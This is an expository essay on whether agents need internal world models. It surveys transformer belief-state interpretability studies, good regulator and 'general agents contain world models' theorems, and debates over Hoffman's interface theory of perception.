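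Baltieri and colleagues conclude that people who study the insides of AI systems should ask whether an internal state is a state of the environment, of the agent or of the two together before asking whether it is a belief state or a predictive state.

### Belief states inside transformers

An ideal predictor would track belief states or something equivalent, but cruder methods might be enough for a trained system. Researchers have looked for belief states in transformers, the neural networks behind large language models. A transformer reads a sequence of tokens, such as words or letters, and predicts the next one. Each of its layers updates a list of numbers called the residual stream.

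In the first such study, *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained a small transformer only on tokens from a hidden Markov model, which is like a POMDP without actions or rewards. Their Markov model had three hidden states, so a belief state was three probabilities adding up to 1, which can be drawn as a point in a triangle. The points that an ideal observer can reach form a fractal. Shai and colleagues used linear regression to predict the ideal observer's belief state from the 64 numbers in the transformer's final residual stream, and its predictions reproduced the fractal.

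Regression can find patterns that aren't there, so the analysis was repeated with the belief states shuffled among the inputs. All the points then collapsed to the middle of the triangle. The fractal also became sharper during training.

The other main experiment tested whether the network stored more than its forecast of the next token. The data came from a process in which two random bits are followed by a third that is 1 exactly when the first two differ. An ideal observer of this process passes through 36 belief states, many of which give the same forecast for the next token but different forecasts for later ones. The network was trained only to predict the next token, yet it represented such states differently. Distances between its internal representations closely matched distances between belief states ($R^2$ = 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect match), but matched distances between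 next-token forecasts much less closely ($R^2$ = 0.31).

These results don't settle whether the network represents hidden states or only forecasts. The forecasts in a linear predictive state are weighted sums of beliefs. When the beliefs are also weighted sums of the forecasts, as on the paired ring, if linear regression can recover one, it can also recover the other.

In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) use a more neutral term, "predictive vector", for what the network tracks. They combined five independent sources into a single stream with a vocabulary of 432 tokens and nothing to indicate that it had separate sources. Two of the sources came from a broader class of processes, in which the vector need not be a list of probabilities for hidden states, and regression recovered those vectors too.

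Tracking every combination of the five sources would take 242 dimensions, while tracking each source separately takes only 10. The network's activity settled into about 10 dimensions, and larger networks with room for all 242 behaved similarly. When the researchers changed the process so that separate tracking made predictions worse, the networks still began by tracking the sources separately and added dimensions only gradually. At least early in training, they used fewer dimensions even though this made their predictions less accurate.

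All these networks were trained on the same processes that the researchers then looked for inside them. Large language models train mainly on ordinary text, but in 2025 Dai and colleagues found that they can also learn to predict a hidden Markov model from a long sample in the prompt. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026), Balcells, Lee and colleagues looked for the belief states behind this ability. They gave six openly available language models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of which they designed for the study. The language models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. Linear regression recovered the belief states with a best $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the process and the language model.

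Balcells and colleagues also edited the part of the residual stream that encoded the belief state so that it encoded a different one. The models' predictions generally shifted to fit the new belief, but inserting a random belief did not have this effect. This is better evidence than regression alone because it shows that the models use this part of the residual stream.

The models did not predict as well as an ideal observer, though. The model that Balcells and colleagues describe in most detail typically did about as well as a predictor that uses only the last three to five letters. The researchers also chose processes that the models could predict well. And since a belief state includes the forecast for the next token, that forecast alone might explain why their changes affected the models' predictions.

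Regression can succeed even on an untrained network. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained 15 small transformers on four-state hidden Markov models and used regression to recover the belief states with an $R^2$ of up to 0.93. Regression worked about as well on an untrained transformer with the same design and on a list of the last four tokens. Recent tokens evidently carry much of the information in a belief state, and even an untrained network preserves that information.

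The evidence is still limited for models of natural language. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* describes a 2026 search for similar structures in a large language model, in which only one candidate passed both a prediction test and an intervention test.

In most of these experiments no agent acts, so there is only one process to model. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (*Beliefs in feedback*, 2026) linked two simple artificial agents in a loop, so that each one's outputs were the other's inputs, and trained a transformer on the record of both. Using regression, they found each agent's belief state in a separate part of the residual stream, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.992. Replacing one agent's part could shift the transformer's predictions almost all the way to what Bayes' rule required, although this did not work for every pair of agents they tried.

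The transformer in this experiment has a joint model, since it predicts both agents and chooses nothing. Its two separate belief states don't show that it has discovered two agents. Ehrlich and colleagues proved that two agents in a loop could have produced any joint record of this kind, so a two-part model always exists, whatever produced the record.

A joint model may also lack information an agent would need to choose differently. Kim notes that learning to predict what happens does not by itself reveal what would happen under other actions. A transformer trained on the coin and its controller could predict every reading as well as possible without representing what a third hold would show.

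## Does acting well require a model of the world itself?

The transformers in these experiments only had to predict, but an agent also has to act. For more than fifty years, people have tried to prove that nothing can act well without a model of what it acts on. The theorems define "acting well" and "model" differently, and much of the disagreement about them comes from those definitions.

### The good regulator theorem

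The first theorem came from cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, argued that a successful controller must model the system it controls. They hoped to give neurologists a theory of what a brain must do, since a brain regulates its owner's survival.

In Conant and Ashby's setup, the system is in some state $S$, the regulator makes a response $R$, and together they determine an outcome $Z$. When a hunter shoots at a pheasant, $S$ includes the bird's flight, $R$ is what happens in the hunter's brain, and $Z$ is a hit or a miss. Conant and Ashby measured success by the entropy of $Z$, which is zero if the outcome is always the same and grows as outcomes become more varied. An optimal regulator makes this entropy as low as possible.

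Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest optimal regulator always makes the same response to the same state, so a function $h: S \to R$ describes everything it does. Suppose an optimal regulator sometimes made different responses to one state, and these led to different outcomes. Shifting some probability from one response to the other, in whichever direction made the two outcomes' probabilities more unequal, would lower the entropy of the outcomes, so the regulator could not have been optimal. All its responses to a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, and always using one of them is simpler and works equally well.

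Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model because its actions are the system's states "seen through" the function $h$. This is a very weak kind of model. Suppose the robot on the alternating ring, with doors at cells 1 and 3, must be beside a door after every move. It can stay put at a door and step forward from a wall. These two rules assign a move to each cell, but the robot can't use them to predict anything. If it must instead make the reading change at every step, it can just keep stepping forward, and $h$ then assigns the same move to every cell. Low entropy is also an odd measure of success, because a robot that always ended up beside a wall would score as well as one that always ended up beside a door.

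Conant and Ashby acknowledged that some optimal regulators are not models, but considered these unnecessarily complex. John Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, said their paper had "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen on a math paper". In his repaired theorem, the regulator must pass what it knows through an information bottleneck, and an optimal regulator that keeps no more than it needs must then build a real model. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, makes a similar complaint about the 1970 definition and suggests that a model should also make predictions that represent variables in the system, which the agent can use to guide its behaviour.

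### Using the world as its own model

The roboticist Rodney Brooks doubted that intelligent behaviour needs such predictions. In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), he proposed that the world is its own best model, because an agent that can look again does not need an internal copy. For example, if a builder bricks up the door in cell 3, a door-seeking robot that relies on an old plan will still stop there, while the robot with two rules will get the reading "wall" and move on.

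Brooks was arguing against a particular kind of representation. A later study, *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective*, quotes his remark that critics often took him to advocate no representation at all. It also quotes his description of traditional AI as expecting an objective model of separate objects, tracked over time and matched one-to-one with things in the world. The tick and the door-seeking robot both manage without such a model.

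### Beliefs in the eye of an observer

A new version of the good regulator theorem is meant to cover examples like these. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves that an observer can interpret any agent that succeeds at a regulation task as having beliefs about its environment and updating them.

They describe the agent and its environment together by a pair $(x, y)$, where $x$ is the agent's internal state and $y$ is the state of the environment. The observer decides which pairs are good, such as those in which a room is between 19 and 25 °C. The agent is a good regulator if there is a regulating set $R$, a non-empty set of good pairs that the whole system never leaves once it is inside. The observer then reads the agent's beliefs off this set:

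$$\psi(x) = \{\, y : (x,y) \in R \,\}$$

An agent in internal state $x$ believes that the environment is in one of the states that $R$ pairs with $x$. This belief is a list of possible states, without the probabilities that a belief state would give them. To count as updating its belief, the agent must include in its new belief every state of the environment that is still possible given its old belief, its action and the new reading. The new belief may also include other states, because Virgo and colleagues allow an agent to forget.

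The proof is short. If the system never leaves $R$, then $R$ pairs every state the environment could have moved to with the agent's new internal state, so the new belief includes all of those environment states. Since every pair in $R$ is good, the agent always believes that its goal is being met.

Suppose the door-seeking robot has two internal states, "search" and "rest". It steps forward when searching and stays put when resting. A reading of "door" puts it into the resting state, and "wall" puts it into the searching state. The observer counts a pair as bad only if the robot is resting beside a wall. Several regulating sets meet the definition, and each gives the robot different beliefs:

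| Regulating set | Belief when searching | Belief when resting |
|---|---|---|
| The largest one | Any of the four cells | Cell 1 or 3 |
| A smaller one | Cell 4 | Cell 1 |
| Another small one | Cell 2 | Cell 3 |

The first row is sensible, but the other two describe the robot as certain of something it could never find out. All three describe the same robot with the same behaviour, and the theorem applies equally to each. The environment in the theorem doesn't have to be the real one either. The robot would also succeed on a ring of six alternating cells, so the observer could interpret it as believing it is on one.

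Virgo and colleagues accept this freedom. They build on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance, in which an observer treats a system as if it had beliefs and goals. On their account, a model belongs as much to the observer as to the agent, although the patterns of behaviour that allow an interpretation are real. They also accept that some interpretations are trivial. A doorstop is a good regulator with only one internal state, so its "belief" never changes. At the other extreme, a detective rules out suspects as clues come in, and his changing beliefs reflect what he has learned.

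Being interpretable as having a belief can't be enough for having it, because the robot would then be certain both that it was in cell 1 and that it was in cell 3. The observer isn't making everything up, though, since the resting state carries the information that there is a door, whichever row of the table one picks. But the robot can't use that information for a second purpose. Its two rules wouldn't help it find the wall after next. By contrast, a detective who knows who committed the crime can use that knowledge to make an arrest, warn a witness or write a report. Competence at many different tasks is therefore better evidence of a model than success at one.

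### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, turned this idea into a theorem. They consider an agent that can be given many goals, each a sequence of subgoals such as "eventually reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher". The number of subgoals is the goal's depth. A goal may also offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might be asked either to repair a machine in a series of steps or to find an engineer and report the fault. A competent robot picks whichever is more likely to work, so its choice indicates which option has the better odds.

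Richens and colleagues assume an environment with finitely many states and fixed rules, where the agent sees which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. About the agent's performance, they assume only that for every goal up to depth $n$, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. If $\delta$ is 0.1, the agent succeeds at least 90% as often as an optimal one.

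They then work out the environment's transition probabilities from the agent's choices alone. Suppose the ring robot can now see the cell numbers, but its forward step from cell 1 reaches cell 2 only 70% of the time. An experimenter who doesn't know this figure gives the robot a goal with two alternatives. The robot must try the step ten times, returning to cell 1 before each new try, and succeed either at most $r$ times or more than $r$ times. Its first move commits it to one alternative.

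If $r$ is 6, "more than 6" has a 65% chance, so an optimal robot picks it. If $r$ is 7, "at most 7" has a 62% chance, so the robot switches to that. From the switch, the experimenter can infer that the step succeeds between about 65% and 74% of the time. With a hundred tries instead of ten, an optimal robot would switch at 70, which narrows the range to about 69.4% to 70.4%.

An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late. Writing $P$ for the true probability of a transition and $\hat P$ for the estimate, Richens and colleagues proved that

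$$\left|\hat P - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For the robot's 70% step, this gives the following limits on the error:

| | Depth 101 | Depth 10,001 |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal agent ($\delta = 0$) | 0.065 | 0.0065 |
| Half as successful as possible ($\delta = 0.5$) | 0.092 | 0.0092 |
| A tenth as successful as possible ($\delta = 0.9$) | 0.205 | 0.020 |

Even an agent that performs badly must contain accurate probabilities if it performs no worse on deep enough goals. Rare events are an exception. If a transition has a probability of 0.001, an optimal agent's estimate could be off by about 0.0045 at a goal depth of 101. That is more than four times the probability itself, so the agent might ignore the event.

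Richens and colleagues proved that an agent whose goals must all be met by its next move can be optimal even if its choices give no information about the size of any transition probability. It only has to know which move is most likely to work, and that can be the same move whether it works 70% or 95% of the time.

They also tried the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guarantees nothing about them. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as goal depth increased, at about the rate the theorem suggests.

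This is a serious reply to Brooks, at least for agents with long and varied goals. The robot has to commit before its first try at the step, so it can't look to see what happens and use the world as its own model. Any information it needs about the odds must already be in its policy, the rule that determines its actions. The observer also has much less freedom than in the theorem of Virgo and colleagues, because nobody can interpret the robot that switches at 70 as having a 30% step.

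Still, the theorem doesn't specify how the agent stores this information. The policy might be a table of answers, with the probabilities implicit in its entries. Richens and colleagues say they prove that the policy encodes a model, but they make no claim about whether the agent uses it to plan or what the agent knows in any deeper sense. They also leave open what happens when the agent can't see which state it is in.

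### Goals about what the agent cannot see

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, proved that an agent that is good enough at these goals must contain the world's transition probabilities, even if every state of the world looks the same to it.

Cifuentes first extended the original theorem to agents that choose at random. Here the agent has to be more than half as successful as possible, because an agent that tosses a coin between two opposite alternatives always gets at least half the best score and reveals nothing. With $n$ tries at the transition, the limit on the error becomes

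$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)L}{n}} + \frac{2L}{3n} + \frac{1}{n}, \qquad L = \log\frac{2(1-\delta)}{1-2\delta}$$

and $L$ grows without limit as $\delta$ approaches one half.

He then showed that the same limit holds when the agent sees only observations. For example, suppose the engineer gives the robot on the alternating ring a new move, a jump, which takes it to the opposite cell 80% of the time and otherwise returns it to where it started. The robot again reads only "door" or "wall". Opposite cells look alike, so a jump never changes the reading, and the robot learns nothing about the 80% no matter how many times it jumps.

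Now the engineer sets a goal about the first ten jumps from cell 1. The robot can achieve it by stepping forward first and then landing in cell 3 on at most seven of those jumps, or by stepping back first and then landing there on more than seven. The chance of more than seven is 68%, so an optimal robot steps back. After that it doesn't need to know where it is. If it keeps moving at random, it will sooner or later have jumped from cell 1 ten times, and nothing it does can change the odds of where those jumps land. It may achieve the goal without being able to tell that it has. Only the first move requires knowledge, which is that a jump from cell 1 has an 80% chance of landing in cell 3.

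Cifuentes notes that the theorem holds because the goals are about hidden states, and that if they were about observations instead, an agent could be optimal without knowing the world. In the extreme case where every state gives the same observation, the best way to act doesn't depend on the transition probabilities. The ring is a less extreme example. If the engineer asks whether more than seven of the first ten jumps from a door will be followed by the reading "door", the answer is yes, and it would still be yes if the jump crossed the ring only 20% of the time. Cifuentes leaves open which transition probabilities an agent must know to be optimal at goals about observations.

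That restriction raises the question of how any agent could become so capable. The robot could not have learned the 80% from its readings. The engineer might have programmed that figure in, or might have rewarded the robot in training according to where it really landed, in which case the rewards would have worked like an extra sensor. The theorem shows what an agent this good must contain, but gives no reason to think that an agent confined to its own readings could be this good.

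Cifuentes also notes that moving at random is optimal here only because the agent has unlimited time, and that the theorem might fail if slowness carried a penalty.

He also showed that much simpler goals are enough when the agent doesn't choose at random and sees the state it is in. For the robot's 70% step, the experimenter can let the robot choose whether to aim for a run of successes or a single failure. Three successes in a row have a 34% chance and one failure has a 30% chance, so an optimal robot picks the successes. Four in a row have only a 24% chance, so it then picks the failure. From these two choices alone, the experimenter can tell that the step's chance of success is between about 68% and 72%.

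### Bets on future observations

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) starts from goals about observations. Each goal is a bet on a test of the kind used in predictive states, such as "step forward, see a door". The agent bets for or against the result, the actions in the test are carried out, and the agent succeeds if it bet correctly. The bet does not affect the world.

Nayebi measures performance by regret, the share of the best possible success rate that the agent loses. Suppose a result has an 80% chance. An agent that always bets on it wins 80% of the time, and one that always bets against it wins 20% of the time, for a regret of $1 - 0.2/0.8 = 0.75$. In general, if the agent makes the worse bet with probability $w$, and the chance of the result differs from one half by $m$, its regret is

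$$\delta = w\,\frac{4m}{1+2m}$$

An agent with an average regret of 0.03 on bets like this one therefore makes the worse bet only 4% of the time. A wrong choice on a bet that is close to a coin toss adds little regret, so an agent can have low regret without getting such bets right.

Low regret also requires memory. On the paired ring, with doors at cells 1 and 2, a robot with a perfect sensor may have reached a door by stepping forward from a wall or from another door. Another step will certainly lead to a door in the first case and to a wall in the second. A robot that remembers only its latest reading has to bet the same way in both cases, so if they are equally common it loses half its bets. Nayebi proved that any agent incurs regret if its memory does not distinguish between histories that call for opposite, confident bets.

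These results assume less about the agent's competence than the earlier ones. The agent may choose at random and only has to do well on average. But the tests must include enough lopsided bets, and the right answer must sometimes be yes and sometimes no, or an agent that always bet the same way could succeed without remembering anything.

The bets don't reveal exact forecasts, because an agent should bet the same way on a 60% chance as on a 90% chance. Nayebi recovers the forecasts by having the agent choose between the test and lotteries with known odds. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and no regret, the typical error in a recovered forecast is at most 0.05.

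Even then, the result is only a set of forecasts, and the robot on the alternating ring would not need to know how often its jump crosses the ring for any bet about its readings. Nayebi concludes that "necessity is task-relative", because no theorem can show that an agent must make distinctions that its goals never test.

### Which goals reach beyond the agent's view

Goals about observations can require an agent to have memory and a predictive state, but they can't require it to represent distinctions that never show up in its observations. Only goals about the world's hidden states can do that, mainly when those goals are long and the agent has to commit before it can look.

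Many ordinary goals are of this kind. A courier's job is to get a parcel to a customer, whether or not the courier ever finds out that it arrived. But even such a goal may not require the agent to know everything relevant to it. Suppose the robot again has a parcel for the customer behind the door in cell 1 of the alternating ring, and is equally likely to have started in any cell. It can do no better than leave the parcel at the first door it finds, which succeeds half the time. A robot that does this is optimal, because the theorems compare an agent only with the best that anything with the same observations could do. No goal can therefore require the robot to know which door it is beside, although Cifuentes's goals can require it to know how often its jump crosses the ring.

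## Does natural selection favour accurate perception?

The theorems about competent agents begin with goals that somebody has set, but nobody sets an animal's goals. An animal's senses evolved because they helped its ancestors survive and reproduce, and most vision scientists assume that they helped by being veridical, or representing things as they are. For example, a monkey that sees a branch as nearer than it is will probably miss it and fall.

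The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman argues that natural selection favours useful perceptions over true ones, and that useful perceptions generally hide the truth. He calls this the interface theory of perception.

### Perception as a desktop

*The interface theory of perception* (Hoffman, Singh and Prakash, 2015) proposes that human perception works like a computer's desktop. A text file might appear on the desktop as a blue rectangle in the top right corner, but the file itself isn't blue or rectangular, and it isn't in the top right corner of the computer. The icon is useful because it hides the transistors and software that a person would otherwise have to deal with to open the file. In this theory, space and time are our desktop, physical objects are the icons, and neither has to resemble whatever lies behind it.

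The icons still matter, because dragging the blue rectangle to the bin may delete a month's work. Hoffman and Prakash (2014) conclude in *Objects of consciousness* that people should take their perceptions seriously but not literally. For example, it is wise to leave a cobra alone even if it is not really what it appears to be.

Many animals rely on perceptual shortcuts. Dragonflies find water for their eggs by looking for horizontally polarized light. Oil slicks and shiny tombstones also reflect this light, so some dragonflies lay their eggs on them. Male jewel beetles in Australia swarmed over discarded beer bottles that were as brown, glossy and dimpled as the females. Hoffman and colleagues ask why human perception should have evolved differently.

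Their main argument uses a game in which organisms compete for territories. Each territory contains between 0 and 100 units of some resource, such as water. The payoff is highest at 50, because an animal can die of thirst or drown. Each organism perceives the quantity as one of four colours. A realist sees red for the lowest quarter of the range, then yellow, green and blue for the quarters above it. An organism tuned to payoffs sees blue near 50, then green, yellow and red as the quantity gets further from 50 in either direction.

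A realist that sees green knows that the quantity of water is between 50 and 75, but the payoff could be anything from nearly the maximum to less than a quarter of it. Seeing yellow leaves the realist equally uncertain about the payoff. An organism tuned to payoffs learns much more about the payoff from each colour, but it can't tell too little water from too much. In simulations, organisms tuned to payoffs drove realists to extinction, except where the payoff steadily rose or fell with the quantity.

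Hoffman and colleagues expect such exceptions to be rare, partly because so few possible payoff functions steadily rise or fall. Eleven quantities with different payoffs can be ranked in nearly 40 million ways, and the payoff steadily rises or falls with quantity in only two. Prakash, Fields and colleagues (2020), in *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness*, proved more generally that payoff functions almost never preserve the world's structure when there are many states. Payoffs in nature aren't random, though, so these counts are weak evidence that the exceptions are rare. A better reason is that animals have to keep water, salt and oxygen within limits, and the best amount of each is somewhere in the middle.

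### The Fitness-Beats-Truth theorem

In *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, Prakash, Stephens and colleagues turned the argument into a theorem about two strategies. Each organism chooses among several options, and each option gives it a percept $x$. Under either strategy, the organism knows how common each world state $w$ is, how likely that state is to cause each percept, and its payoff $f(w)$. From this it can calculate $P(w \mid x)$, the probability of each state given the percept.

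- **Truth** finds the likeliest world state for each percept and looks up the payoff of that state. It chooses the percept whose likeliest state has the highest payoff.
- **Fitness-only** averages the payoffs of all the states that could have caused the percept, weighted by their probabilities. It chooses the percept with the highest average, $F(x) = \sum_w f(w)\,P(w \mid x)$.

In an example from Prakash and colleagues, the world states are three foods. Suppose the two percepts are smells:

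| Food | Payoff | How common | Chance of smell 1 | Chance of smell 2 | Probability given smell 1 | Probability given smell 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 1/7 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/13 | 1/5 |
| B | 4 | 3/7 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 9/13 | 1/5 |
| C | 3 | 3/7 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 3/13 | 3/5 |

Smell 1 most likely comes from food B, with a payoff of 4, and smell 2 from food C, with a payoff of 3. Truth therefore chooses smell 1, which has an average payoff of $(20 + 36 + 9)/13 = 5$. Smell 2 has an average payoff of $4 + 0.8 + 1.8 = 6.6$, so Fitness-only chooses it and does better. Food A is never the most likely source of a smell, but its payoff is high enough to make smell 2 the better choice.

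The theorem concerns an organism with $|X|$ possible percepts. Over all possible payoff functions and all ways of making states common or rare, the probability that Fitness-only strictly dominates Truth is at least

$$\frac{|X|-3}{|X|-1}$$

This is 1/3 for four percepts, 7/9 for ten and 97/99 for a hundred. Fitness-only strictly dominates Truth if it does at least as well as Truth against either kind of opponent and better against at least one. In a very large population, even a small share of Fitness-only organisms would then eventually take over.

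Fitness-only always picks the percept with the highest average payoff, so Truth can at best equal it. But if both strategies favour the same percept, the organisms compete for it, and the proof no longer guarantees that Fitness-only dominates. Prakash and colleagues put the chance of this at no more than $2/(|X|-1)$, which gives the formula.

That estimate is the weak step because it treats the two strategies' favourites as unrelated, although both depend on the same payoffs and probabilities. Suppose each percept can come from only one world state. The most likely state is then always the real one, and its payoff is the average payoff, so the two strategies always agree. Yet with a hundred such percepts, the formula would still give Fitness-only a 98% chance of strictly dominating. How often Fitness-only wins depends on how ambiguous the percepts are as well as how many there are.

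### A weak opponent

Even where Fitness-only wins, it beats a strategy that discards most of its information. Truth keeps only the most likely state, while Fitness-only uses the probabilities of all the states. These probabilities form a belief state, which describes the world more accurately than the most likely state alone. For example, an organism that concludes "food B" from smell 1 is wrong four times out of thirteen.

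The two strategies also receive the same percepts, so the theorem compares two ways of choosing rather than two kinds of senses. It shows that acting on a single guess can be a mistake, which could be true even if perception were as accurate as possible.

Prakash and colleagues state the theorem conditionally: if perception involves inferring states of the objective world, a strategy that doesn't try to estimate the true state does better. They think the assumption should be dropped. But it can be kept, because an agent that infers the probabilities of all the states and then maximizes its average payoff does just as well.

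A better reply for Hoffman is that evolution could build the two averages, 5 and 6.6, straight into the organism, which would then choose well without representing the foods at all. This works as long as the payoffs stay the same. If the organism falls ill and food A becomes worthless to it, the averages change to about 3.5 for smell 1 and 2.6 for smell 2, so it should switch to smell 1. An organism with only the old averages can't work this out, but one that knows how likely each food is can.

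Prakash and colleagues considered the objection that payoffs change. They replied that both strategies face the same payoff function at any given moment, so Fitness-only keeps its advantage. This is true of a Fitness-only organism that can recalculate its averages, but recalculating them requires information about the world as well as about payoffs.

The colour game compares different senses, so it escapes some of these objections. A commentary for the Psychonomic Society, *Is Interface Theory a Special Case of Q-morphs or Full-blown Solipsism?*, criticises the game because the realist's colours straddle the payoff peak. But the realist would have lost even with better-placed colours. In *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth*, Martínez (2019) let a realist in a similar game put the boundaries between its colours wherever they worked best. It still earned an average of 0.48, against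 0.67 for perception tuned to payoffs (the highest payoff was 1). The realist also had to prefer whichever colour stood for the largest quantity, which is a poor rule when the best quantity is in the middle.

### One perceptual system for many goals

A hypothetical frog's eggs hatch only in moderately salty pools. It can choose where to lay them even if it sees very fresh and very salty pools as the same colour, because the eggs would hatch in neither. But if the larvae it eats live mainly in fresh water, it needs to tell those two kinds of pool apart when it is hungry.

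Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, used this example to introduce evolutionary simulations. The world contained eleven quantities of a resource, and each agent saw every quantity as either red or green. A population of 1,000 agents began with random colour schemes. In each generation, each agent made 100 choices. It always knew which payoff function applied, and it picked a resource of the colour with the higher expected payoff. Agents with higher total payoffs had more offspring, which inherited their colour scheme with occasional mutations.

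Berke and colleagues counted a colour scheme as veridical if it preserved order, so that one colour covered all the lower quantities and the other all the higher ones. They left out payoff functions that steadily rise or fall, because these would favour veridical perception trivially. They ran 1,000 simulations of 1,500 generations for each number of payoff functions:

| Number of payoff functions | Simulations in which a veridical scheme was the most common |
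|---|---|
| 1 | 8% |
| 5 | 12% |
| 200 | More than half |
| 2,000 | 97% |

With one payoff function, perception tuned to payoffs usually won, as in Hoffman's simulations. This time the realists could choose whichever colour gave the highest payoff, so their earlier defeats weren't just the result of a bad decision rule.

Accurate perception can benefit an animal with only a few goals, as long as those goals differ enough. In further simulations with only two payoff functions, veridical schemes won 10% of the time when the functions were almost identical, 91% of the time when they overlapped by about half, and every time when they overlapped by about a tenth.

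In 2012, Hoffman and Singh saw no principled reason why adding goals, each with its own payoff function, should make perception veridical, but they left the question open until somebody modelled it. One reason, found in the simulations, is that a colour scheme that suits one goal often merges states that another goal needs to keep apart, which makes a scheme that preserves order a good compromise.

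An interface theorist could still say that the frog's perception changes with its goal, so that a pool looks different when the frog wants to lay eggs than when it is hungry. Berke and colleagues doubt that human perception works like this. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal even to someone who has just measured them. An earlier study seemed to show that a heavy backpack makes hills look steeper, but the effect vanished when experimenters gave people another explanation for the backpack. Psychologists still disagree about how far goals can change perception, and Berke and colleagues say their conclusion depends on the answer.

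They also conclude that humans "perceive the world as it is, after all", which goes well beyond the simulations. With 2,000 payoff functions, 82% of the final agents only divided the eleven quantities into a lower and a higher half. Such an agent gets the order right but can't distinguish between quantities in the same half.

Other work also suggests that order is worth preserving. Hoffman's best argument for payoffs that peak at intermediate amounts was that animals must keep their bodies in balance. The psychologist Barton Anderson pointed out in 2015 that this need also gives animals a reason to perceive quantities in order. An animal that perceives only payoffs can tell that its water level is wrong, but it can't tell whether to drink because it doesn't know if the level is too low or too high.

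Martínez modelled a beetle, loosely based on real bark beetles, that chooses trees by smell and bark colour. The best strength of smell was 0.2 on dark trees and 0.8 on light ones, and the beetle's sense of smell had no access to bark colour. If perceived strength followed the order of actual strength, the beetle could choose the weakest smell among dark trees and the strongest among light ones. This gave an average payoff of 0.66, compared with 0.44 for the best scheme designed to track payoffs directly. Angelucci and colleagues, in *Does Evolution Favor Accurate Perception*, found that in a changing environment even apparently useless information can raise fitness, up to a point.

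### Which distinctions are worth keeping

*When Does Less Information Pay?* (Shtraukh-Adamsky, Adamsky and colleagues, 2026) explains how a realist can lose by knowing more about the world. Its example is a world with four equally likely states, 00, 01, 10 and 11, where the task is to name the left-hand digit.

One representation groups 00 with 01 and 10 with 11. It narrows four possibilities to two, which is one bit of information, and this is enough to give the left-hand digit correctly every time. Another groups 00 with 10 but keeps 01 and 11 separate. Half the time it identifies the state exactly, which is two bits, and half the time it leaves two possibilities, which is one bit, so it holds 1.5 bits on average. But 00 and 10 have different left-hand digits, so any answer for that group is wrong for one of them, and the answer can be right only 75% of the time.

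The 1.5-bit representation loses because it lacks a distinction the task requires, not because it holds too much information. Adding a distinction while keeping all the existing ones can't lower an agent's best possible score, because the agent can ignore the addition. Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues checked all 135 cases of this kind in their model. The best score rose in 90 and stayed the same in 45.

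This assumes that agents can distinguish states without penalty. An agent that can't tell any of the four states apart scores 50% by always giving the same answer. One that can recognize only state 11 scores 75%, using about 0.81 bits of information. If a perfect score is worth 1 and the penalty for each bit is more than about 0.31, the first agent does better.

The same reasoning applies to Hoffman's colour game. The organism tuned to payoffs divides the quantities into seven bands: blue in the middle, and green, yellow and red on each side. A realist with seven colours could give each band its own. It would then know the payoff just as precisely, and also know whether there was too much water or too little. The realist loses because it has only four colours. Hoffman (2016), in *The Interface Theory of Perception*, restricts his claim to perceptions of equal complexity, but this makes it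 a claim about how to use a limited number of percepts.

Dalla Riva (2026), in *Between Interface and Truth*, worked out mathematically which distinctions selection should keep when an animal has a single perceptual system for all its tasks. For any two world states, he takes the difference between their payoffs in each task, squares it and averages over the tasks:

$$\sigma^2(w_1,w_2) = \mathbb{E}_f\!\left[(f(w_1)-f(w_2))^2\right]$$

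Merging the two states makes the animal's estimates of payoffs worse if the result is above zero, and does no harm if it is zero. Given enough percepts, the best perceptual system therefore separates every pair of states with a result above zero. Dalla Riva also proved that selection will lead a very large population to the best system that mutations can reach.

For the frog, suppose a moderately salty pool is worth 1 for eggs, a fresh pool is worth 1 for food, and everything else is worth 0. If the frog only lays eggs, $\sigma^2$ for fresh and very salty pools is 0, so it can merge them. If it looks for food half the time, $\sigma^2$ is 0.5, and merging them reduces its payoff. A frog with only two colours still has to merge two of the three kinds of pool. If all three are equally common, it should merge fresh with very salty pools when it mostly lays eggs, and moderately salty with very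 salty pools when it mostly looks for food. Only the second scheme preserves the order of saltiness.

Dalla Riva treats Hoffman's result as the special case of a single task, and the simulations of Berke and colleagues as a case with many tasks. This resolves much of the dispute, but partly by changing what "veridical" means. Dalla Riva counts perception as fully veridical if it gives every state of the world a different percept, even if the order of the percepts doesn't match the order of the states.

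### Leaving things out and getting them wrong

Perception can omit what doesn't matter to the organism, and it can also misrepresent what it shows. Hoffman's conclusion requires misrepresentation, but most of his evidence is about omission. Uexküll's tick perceives almost nothing of the meadow around it, yet it gets nothing wrong. The Psychonomic Society's *#interfacetheory*, another commentary, likewise points out that people's inability to see X-rays is a limit of their vision, not an error.

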